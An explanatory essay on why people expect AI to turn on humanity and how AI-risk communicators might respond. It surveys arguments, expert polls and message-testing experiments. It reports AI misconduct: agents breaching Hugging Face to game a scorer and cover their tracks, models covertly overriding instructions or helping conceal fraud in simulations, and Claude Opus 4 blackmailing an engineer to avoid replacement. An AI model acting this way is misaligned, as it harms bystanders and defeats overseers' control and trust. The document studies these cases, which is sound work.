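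The machine studies the conscious creatures on Earth and finds that they suffer much more than they realise, because evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems. It also notices that suffering, unlike joy, comes with an urgent need for change, which is why most people think helping someone in pain is more important than making a contented person happier. The machine concludes that human values, once made consistent, rank reducing suffering above creating happiness.

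The AI also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. People cannot accept this because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to go on living.

The scenario avoids two of the usual objections. The machine works from values that people already have, so the scenario does not require moral facts, which Metzinger does not believe in. The orthogonality thesis does not count against it either, because Metzinger assumes the machine is benevolent.

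This machine feels sorry for people and every other animal that can suffer, whereas the one in the everyday story blames people for wars and extinct species. People therefore could not change its mind by behaving better. It also has no obvious reason to kill them. Metzinger explains that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, so humanity would end peacefully. Russell's climate system could bring about the same end by persuading people to have fewer children, though its only aim would be to reduce emissions.

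Metzinger says the scenario is "not a prediction" and doesn't estimate its probability. He also admits that its claim about the amount of suffering "might be false", or that people could make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain. A benevolent superintelligence might help them, which would again be reform. Wild animals would still suffer, and Metzinger doubts that even a superintelligence could free them from it.

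Another weakness is how the machine treats the wish to live. It is supposed to respect human interests fully, and for most people staying alive is one of the most important. The machine dismisses this wish as a bias because evolution produced it. But evolution also produced the dislike of pain, which the whole argument relies on. The machine needs some other reason for discounting the wish to live while trusting the dislike of pain.

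Metzinger expects humans to declare war on such a machine immediately. He doesn't say how the machine would respond. A kind machine might give up, or it might decide that a short war was better than another million years of suffering. Metzinger has at least shown that people could build a well-meaning machine and still be appalled by its conclusions.

### How a machine could kill people without judging them

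Researchers who worry about extinction mostly worry about machines that pursue the wrong goal, and their argument doesn't depend on whether such a machine has any opinion of humanity. Swoboda and colleagues call this the more prominent concern in the literature and set out the reasoning in five steps. The following example shows how the steps fit together. A drug company tells a very capable AI to get as many medicines approved as possible.

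The first step is that people find it hard to specify what they want. The company wants healthy patients, but it has asked the AI for approvals, and an AI could get more approvals by faking trial results. Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he could not eat.

Instrumental convergence is the second step. An instrumental goal is a means to some other goal, as money usually is. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some instrumental goals would be useful for almost any final goal. The drug AI cannot get anything approved if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. If the company gave it a new objective, it would stop working on the old one, so it also has a reason to protect its current objective. More computers, money and intelligence would help it too. An AI that designs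 bridges would have the same reasons.

Next, the AI becomes much more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at doing so and could far surpass humans. The company then discovers the faked trials and tries to shut the AI down or change its objective, but the AI resists. It wins because it is better than people at planning and persuasion.

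At this point in the argument, humans have lost control but are still alive. Soares adds that the AI would use up resources people need to live, or would get rid of people because they might build a rival. How likely this is depends on what the AI wants and how much of the world it needs. An AI that wants as many approvals as possible has no natural stopping point. It might keep regulators alive to sign the forms, but that would do little to protect everyone else.

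This account shares only one premise with the everyday argument, that the machine would be able to turn against humanity. It doesn't depend on there being moral truths, on the machine judging humanity, or on the machine having particular feelings, so it is much harder to refute by arguing that a wise machine would be kind.

The account also undermines one reason some people give for not minding extinction, that the machines that replaced us might be better than we are. If the orthogonality thesis is right, humanity's successor could be brilliant and care about nothing except drug approvals. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could love strange and alien minds too, but they think rushing to build superintelligence would ruin such hopes.

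### The sceptics' case

Instrumental convergence shows that power would be useful to an AI, but not that an AI would try to get it. Seizing power is also risky and takes a lot of resources. An AI that has to book a flight needs a little money and a working internet connection, and it would gain nothing from seizing power. Many of the tasks people give AI systems are limited in this way. The argument is strongest for an AI that pursues an open-ended goal over a long time, regardless of the consequences, and sceptics can reasonably ask why anyone would build one.

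Defenders answer that companies do want AI systems that pursue ambitious goals for months without help, because such systems would be worth a lot of money. Training can also produce goals that nobody chose. This is a good answer, but it makes the danger depend on what companies build and how they train it, so we can't tell how large the danger is from instrumental convergence alone.

Another common reply is that people will have many chances to step in before a disaster, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. A company could notice the first faked trial and correct the AI long before it was too powerful to stop. Whether that happens depends largely on whether the AI hides its misbehaviour and whether the company is willing to lose money by stopping it.

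Critics in the media more often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and an editorial in the journal *Nature* have both made this argument. Critics also say that such talk attracts investment and lets technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the boom in investment, and think the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply. In any case, the argument is about what people should discuss, and a danger that distracts them from other problems can still be real.

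### AI researchers do not share one view

Few AI researchers name extinction when asked to describe their biggest worry about AI in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI research, in June and July 2024. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the 3,718 answers were sorted by hand. About 11% were about malicious use, 10% about other misuse, 9% about misinformation, 7% about jobs and only 3% about existential risk. One researcher was less worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL or Skynet than about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

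The 3% leaves out some people who worry about losing control of AI. The full list of topics in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* shows another 4% for alignment and control and 1% for humans losing their power to act. The question also allowed only one worry, so a researcher who thought extinction fairly likely but expected fraud to be a problem sooner might have written about fraud.

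Asking for probabilities gives a very different impression. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the organisation AI Impacts, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treated researchers as forecasters and hid how uncertain they were, and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The objection is fair, but their own question only shows what researchers put first, not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

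The most recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow. The estimate rose to 10% if progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts answered in May and June 2026, before the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Their forecasts include people using AI as a weapon, so they do not show how likely the experts think AI is to cause such a catastrophe on its own.

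A much smaller survey asked what researchers believe about the machines themselves. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 replied, most of them academics.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
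| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

The researchers' answers fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could switch it off and that the risks were exaggerated. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to resist. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a similar division among the public, between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as a person.

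Of the researchers surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the argument may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Some of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people working on AI risk, which would strengthen the link between knowledge and concern.

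None of these surveys included a question about whether an AI would condemn humanity. They also do not show that experts as a group either expect AI to turn on people or dismiss the idea.

### What AI systems have wanted so far

The most serious incident to date was not caused by a low opinion of humans. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other were communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

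Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, but they tried to get a passing score anyway. They already had the answers, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers not obtained in the intended way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared them to students stealing an answer key, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

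Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report lists some less common motives, including finding solutions to particular tasks and getting resources the group could share. The agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". When they tried to cover their tracks, they were mostly trying to deceive the scorer.

This fits the side-effect account quite well. The agents pursued a goal that differed from what OpenAI wanted, and they looked for information and resources because these would help them achieve it. A company that had nothing to do with the test was harmed as a result. The agents showed little sign of a survival instinct, since some risked failing their own task, or ended their work early, to get information for the others. Simple versions of the side-effect account did not predict that kind of teamwork either.

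The investigators studied the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what drove the agents. There was so much text that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to other AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. Still, widespread hostility towards people would have been hard to miss in so much text.

AI models have come closer to acting on a moral judgement in simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional AI laboratory that plans to remove a model's capacity for introspection. The AI agent running the experiments has already objected that this model could then no longer withdraw its consent, but the project's leader has overruled the agent. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of 12 models to see whether they would go along with the decision.

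Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it explained that it had put its own assessment above its instructions. The other models interfered less often and almost always told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered openly in 13 runs. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes warned investors that its user was cheating them, but in other runs it helped him cover up the fraud.

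These results give some support to the premise that a machine that thinks something is wrong will act on it, even against the people in charge. But the models were objecting to one experiment or one man's fraud, and they tried to protect those they saw as victims. In none of these cases did a model judge humanity as a whole. The researchers had also searched for situations in which models would misbehave, and the agent read in the story's records that it had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

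### Could stories about hostile AI make it hostile?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories in which AI attacks people. If they learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, the common expectation that a smart AI will turn against humanity could help bring that about.

Anthropic thinks something like this has already happened. In a 2025 test, its model Claude Opus 4 learned that engineers were going to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers designed the scenario so that the model's only real options were to accept being replaced or try blackmail. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" and show policymakers what could go wrong.

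A year later, Anthropic said it believed Claude had picked up the behaviour from online writing about evil AIs that want to survive (Euronews, 2026). Futurism's *Blame Game* accused the company of shifting the blame to humanity at large.

Anthropic's evidence is suggestive. Kutasov and colleagues argue that Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, so when Claude had to act by itself in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text and treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

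This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. Similarly, aspirin can relieve a headache, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause one. To find out what hostile stories do, researchers have to change how many of them a model is initially trained on.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary internet text and another on the same text with most of the material about AI removed, including stories about evil machines such as HAL. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. They then tested all four on thousands of questions about what an AI should do in a difficult situation, each with one good and one bad option. The bad options included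 avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. Some questions matched the situations in the artificial documents, and others covered new ones.

| What the model read | Bad choices, matching situations | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

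Training text about AI clearly affected the models' answers. But adding examples of AI behaving badly made only a small difference, and none in new situations. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so a rate of 51% suggests little preference for it. Adding examples of AI behaving well had a far larger effect.

AI companies also train their models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on text about AIs behaving badly made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which made the behaviour easier to train away. But bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them late in the first stage of training. The advantage of good examples lasted through the further training.

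The models were far smaller than the ones people use, and they only answered multiple-choice questions. The experiment also does not show that fiction in particular is to blame, because the filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories. Some of that research describes in detail how an AI might deceive people or resist being switched off, so safety researchers' warnings could be part of the problem.

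If stories influence AI systems, the systems should pick up whatever motives the stories contain. The best-known fictional machines mostly attack to defend themselves, and the tests measured behaviour of that kind, such as blackmail to avoid being replaced. An AI could also learn from fiction to make speeches calling humans a disease, repeating a judgement that human writers made first.

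## How should people who explain AI risk respond?

Someone who expects AI to condemn humanity may be right to worry about AI but wrong about the reason. People who explain AI risk have to decide whether to correct the reason, leave it alone or talk about something else. No experiment appears to have tested such a correction, but researchers have tested other messages about AI. They measured what people believed afterwards, how worried they were or what they were willing to do, and a message may change one of these without changing the others.

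### Do warnings about extinction distract people from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from more immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

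One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about present harms, such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ mainly in content. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

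The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the May experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance. There was no such drop in the larger June experiment. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones throughout.

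Hoes, who announced the paper with the phrase "sci-fi doom", had little reason to want this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post by a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, objects to the phrase but accepts the finding.

The experiments address only part of the complaint. Readers can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, and nobody measured how editors or legislators divide their attention. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading, so the ratings don't show how long the effect lasted.

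### Which messages make people willing to act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They take extinction seriously, but had already argued on psychological grounds that it was a poor theme for campaigns.

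An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method stops people from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs scored best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

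The scores only compare the messages with each other, so they don't show that the extinction messages failed to persuade anyone. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence can greatly lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health because of a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Finally, respondents only chose between messages, which doesn't show whether they would act on them. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the winning theme might lead few people to write to politicians.

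A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, reports that the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of readers willing to act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

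Extinction was a weak theme for getting people to act in both tests. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind environmental harms in the British one, so a campaigner in one country probably shouldn't copy the ranking from the other.

### Can an argument change how likely people think extinction is?

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on the case for extinction risk from AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

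The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from ranges and the median moved up by only one range. Newcomers' answers changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

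The study had no control group, and its participants had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Some may have given higher answers afterwards because they thought the organisers wanted them to. Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study.

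Short written arguments seem to do much less. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, wanted to know whether the public would reject the arguments its own writers found weak. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the organisation's four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, then read one argument and estimated the chance again.

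The arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build highly competent AI agents without working out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average increase was about 1.3%.

An eleventh "argument" was a decoy predicting that AI would contribute a lot to making music. People found it more compelling than most of the real ones, though it did little to raise their estimates. So when people call a message about AI convincing, that may be weak evidence that it has convinced them.

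The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader of the results suggested this was because the text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while the average participant had started at 24%. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people making catastrophic tools or changing the world too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including AI as a second intelligent species, ranked lower. The effects were small, so the ranking could easily change in another poll.

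In the first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to present both sides and still alarm people. But the Harvard audience heard counterarguments too, and its estimates went up. Soares could answer each objection on the spot, whereas the counterarguments in the first poll went unanswered.

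### Real incidents and famous names

A true story may persuade people when a famous name does not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of American focus groups, held in July and August to look for a message in favour of safety rules that would persuade both conservatives and liberals. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

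The first script supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

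Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures. It changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The incident was also in the news between the rounds. Still, the result fits Jain's explanation that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects.

The incident can also help explain motives, because the agents were mostly trying to learn how their test was scored. If a script says only that "the AI escaped and deceived people", the audience has to guess the motive, and Engagious' participants did start talking about *The Terminator* and *2001*.

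### The case for correcting the motive

Some prominent communicators think talk of evil robots makes people dismiss the danger. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people find them ridiculous. The writer Sam Harris has called the idea that AI will spontaneously become malicious a "cartoon fear" that nobody serious holds.

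The evidence for this is weak. When Americans told Rethink Priorities why they rejected the extinction statement, few blamed science fiction. Engagious found that people were more persuaded in the round where they mentioned the most films, although the films may not have contributed.

A better reason to correct a mistaken account of the AI's motive is that it can lead people to choose a precaution that would leave the danger in place. The table is based on the assumption that the side-effect account is right.

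| What someone believes | Remedy it suggests | Why the danger could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only a conscious AI would turn on people | Keep AI unconscious | A system can pursue a goal without feeling anything |
| A wiser AI would be kinder | Trust it with more as it gets smarter | It may understand morality without caring about it |
| AI would condemn humanity for its behaviour | Behave better and show that people are worth keeping | It isn't judging anyone's behaviour |
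| AI would attack in self-defence | Promise never to switch it off | It still has the wrong goal, and nobody can stop it |
| AI would want power or revenge | Build it without ambition or resentment | It may seek power as a means to something else |

Some of these remedies are worthwhile for other reasons. Cutting emissions is good for people regardless of its effect on AI, and avoiding conscious machines might prevent suffering. These remedies become a problem when they replace precautions that would work.

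Trusting the AI's wisdom is probably the most dangerous of the five remedies, because people would relax their safeguards just as the system became more capable of harm. There is also better evidence that people might choose it than any of the others, since the British participants who read about OmegaAI usually trusted a more intelligent AI more. People with the judgement motive may be open to it too. If they think a superintelligence would see moral truth clearly, they may feel they have no right to overrule it, or even that humanity would deserve whatever the AI did to it. But nobody seems to have measured whether they prefer any of these remedies.

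Corrections can also fail. For his *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to read an essay on AI risk and answer questions about it. One commenter found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if it wanted to turn the universe into paperclips and couldn't be reasoned out of it. The paperclip machine is the standard example of a harmful goal without malice, but it doesn't work on people who think intelligence includes being open to reason. People with the judgement motive are likely to think this way, because they expect intelligence to bring moral insight.

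Another commenter's comparison with chess might work better. Just as good players seldom go straight for checkmate, a machine with a trivial goal could spend years on science, business and politics, and would not look at all stupid.

### The case for leaving it alone

In a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer skluug argues that communicators should stop denying that AI risk is like *The Terminator*. The main case for concern is that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. Anyone who has seen the film already understands both ideas. If an expert calls the film nonsense and then describes machines wiping out humanity, they will feel stupid or suspect that the expert is hiding something.

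The essay also points out that Skynet acts in self-defence, which is close to what many researchers fear. Films can also help a cause. The philosopher Toby Ord credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping win support for defending Earth against asteroids.

People also don't need the right motive to support sensible rules. A majority of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred safeguards to either a ban or no rules, as respondents in other polls do. Participants in Engagious's July focus groups supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

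In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that support for penalties hardly depends on whether a machine or a person starts the trouble. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. Of those surveyed, 69% supported major fines for the company if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% did if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Only 43% supported such fines if an AI gave a student wrong study help. People seem to care much more about how serious the harm is than about the motive behind it.

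This is a good argument for not correcting people's ideas about an AI's motive when the question is whether to have safeguards at all. It is weaker when people have to choose between safeguards. An off switch, for example, appeals to almost everyone, but a capable AI might have reasons to disable it. A voter who doesn't know this may be satisfied with a switch that works only if the AI cooperates. Someone who thinks the danger is that an AI will have a low opinion of humanity might also be reassured by a chatbot that says it loves people.

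How useful comparisons with *The Terminator* are also depends on what people remember of the films. Matt Yglesias agrees with skluug in *The case for Terminator analogies*, but admits that people who saw the films once 20 years ago mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights.

### The case for starting with concrete harms

Trippenbach and colleagues would avoid the dispute by talking about jobs and children. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about events with no connection to their own lives. They admit that no experiment has shown that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI.

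They hope that rules passed because of familiar harms will also reduce unfamiliar ones. If lawmakers respond to a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide by requiring independent tests before release, the same testers could later look for signs that a system is resisting control. The entrepreneur's post compares this with Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a girl who died after seeing harmful content on social media. The law covered far more than the kind of content that had harmed her.

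Parents who are angry about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which does nothing about a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues accept this and say that campaigners would have to push deliberately for broader rules. Campaigners should then be open about their wider aim, because supporters who joined to protect children could feel used if they later found out that the organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

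Some safety groups already mix the two subjects. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required online creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe.

The best message also depends on the audience. A politician who can introduce a bill may respond differently from a voter who can only sign a petition. According to the entrepreneur's post, the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support safety measures.

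Starting with concrete harms doesn't correct anyone's picture of a hostile AI, but people who explain AI risk often don't need to correct it. A parent can demand safer chatbots without having a view on what a superintelligence would want.

### Does talk of extinction mislead in itself?

Other critics think that communicators shouldn't present AI as a threat to human survival, whatever motive they give it. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that takeover scenarios "reflect a misunderstanding of AI" and distract from more likely risks. The *Nature* editorial that made the distraction argument also called stories about existential risk fearmongering and "not constructive". Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry. One remarked that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are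 vivid, but that the scenarios they describe aren't necessarily the greatest risk.

That remark is fair, especially on this subject, because the idea of a machine that condemns humanity is vivid but poorly supported by argument. People who explain AI risk mislead their audience when they describe extinction in detail but leave out how much researchers disagree about its probability.

The broader objection depends on whether the danger is real, which studies of audiences can't settle. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers the *Nature* editorial by arguing that even a fairly small chance of enormous damage deserves serious attention. The attack on Hugging Face also makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, although a break-in at one company is very far from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction in what individual readers worry about.

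### The mental-models method

In *Our Mental Models Approach*, the risk communication researchers Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) decide which mistakes are worth correcting by starting from the principle that a message should tell people what they need to know and don't already know. A mental model is a person's working picture of how something happens, much like a folk theory. The researchers complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, show the draft to colleagues for approval, and then blame the public if it misses the point.

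Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, by Baruch Fischhoff and Kara Morgan, divides the method into five steps:

1. Find out what decisions the audience faces, and which scientific knowledge bears on them.
2. Draw the experts' knowledge as an influence diagram, in which arrows connect the factors that affect the outcome.
3. Interview members of the audience with open questions, to learn how they think about the subject in their own words.
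4. Compare the two pictures and look for gaps on both sides.
5. Write a message that fills the important gaps, test it on people like its intended readers, and revise it.

The book *Risk Communication*, by Morgan, Fischhoff and two co-authors, also covers follow-up questionnaires. Interviews with a few dozen people can reveal a mistaken belief, but a larger survey is needed to find out how common it is.

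People who misunderstand a risk may not see how to fix it. In interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, people assumed that it contaminated a house for a long time, like toxic waste. In fact, the problem is easy to fix. A homeowner who doesn't know this might see little point in testing for radon. A stronger warning would frighten her without telling her that the problem is easy to fix.

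Sometimes the experts are missing something. Food safety specialists in Kenya wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant and couldn't understand why they refused. Interviews revealed that customers didn't want the treated meat because they feared the chemicals. Specialists in AI risk could be missing something too, since many of them start from a machine's goals, while the public worries more about the people who control it.

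For AI, the decision might be which rules a voter should ask a representative to support. The influence diagram could run from how a company trains a system to the goals the system ends up with, then to how much access it has, whether testers notice a problem and whether the company acts on it. The diagram would also have to show that specialists disagree about how controllable advanced AI will be.

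Many lay beliefs will not matter for this decision. A voter's choice doesn't depend on whether she pictures metal skeletons or a voice in a data centre, but it depends a lot on whether she thinks that a kind-sounding AI is safe or that people can always switch an AI off. A communicator needs to address the judgement motive only if it makes her prefer a false remedy or give up.

Even a well-designed warning may not help people decide. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, used ideas from the mental-models method to write warnings about asking chatbots for health information. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard one-line disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks. The cards were either general or specific to health, with or without an explanation of how chatbots produce errors.

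The cards reduced people's trust in chatbots by almost half a standard deviation, and the health-specific ones reduced it further. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew more about AI felt more confident with the cards than with the disclaimer, while people who don't enjoy thinking hard felt less confident. By analogy, a message about extinction could make people trust AI less but leave them not knowing what to ask for.

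### Rewriting a message

Suppose a campaign group has drafted this leaflet:

> Scientists warn that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. We must act now, before the machines turn against us.

One reader of the leaflet is a retired teacher who expects an intelligent machine to see what people have done to the planet and get rid of them. She agrees with the leaflet but learns nothing from it, because "turn against us" fits what she already believes. She might take "act now" to mean that people should stop cutting down forests.

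A version written for her could go like this:

> An AI could be dangerous even if it had no opinion of us. It would not have to see the harm humans do and decide to get rid of us, as you may expect. Companies train AI to get results, and it sometimes gets them in ways nobody wanted. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. A far more capable AI with the wrong goal could do much more damage, and might stop people from switching it off. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Treating the planet better is worth doing, but it would not prevent this. You could ask your representative to support independent testing of powerful AI before companies release it.

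The first sentence describes the teacher's own belief so that she can see the leaflet is about the danger she has in mind. It says "you may expect" because nobody knows how many people share the belief. The second sentence corrects it, and the real incident gives her an example of harm without hatred. The leaflet then rules out the remedy she is most likely to think of and offers one that fits the danger better.

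The leaflet leaves out paperclips, consciousness and the orthogonality thesis, because its reader can decide whether to write to her representative without them. It would need a different second sentence for a reader who thought only conscious machines were dangerous. It also doesn't promise that testing will keep people safe, because an AI might behave well only during tests.

### Testing the new version

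The cheapest option is a think-aloud test, in which perhaps a dozen people who hold the judgement motive read the leaflet and say whatever comes into their heads. It might show, for example, that readers take "the wrong goal" to mean an evil goal, which would bring back the idea the leaflet is meant to correct. The group could then try the wording "a goal that doesn't match what people want" on new readers.

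After that, the group would need to run a randomised experiment. To find participants, it could ask a large sample an open question about how AI might come to harm people, then invite back those who describe an AI condemning humanity. Waiting a week or two before the second survey would make its purpose less obvious to them.

Participants would then read one of four texts: the original leaflet, the new one, the new one without its first sentence, or an unrelated text of the same length. The third version is included because the first sentence repeats a mistaken belief, which might strengthen it. The unrelated text is a control, like AI Impacts' decoy about music, because some people change their answers whatever they read.

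Afterwards, everyone would explain in their own words why an AI might harm people, and coders who didn't know which text each person had read would sort the answers. Participants would also rate how much various measures would reduce the danger. These would include better human behaviour, a ban on conscious AI, giving a wiser AI more control, and independent testing. Finally, participants could follow a link to write to their own representative, which would show whether anyone acts.

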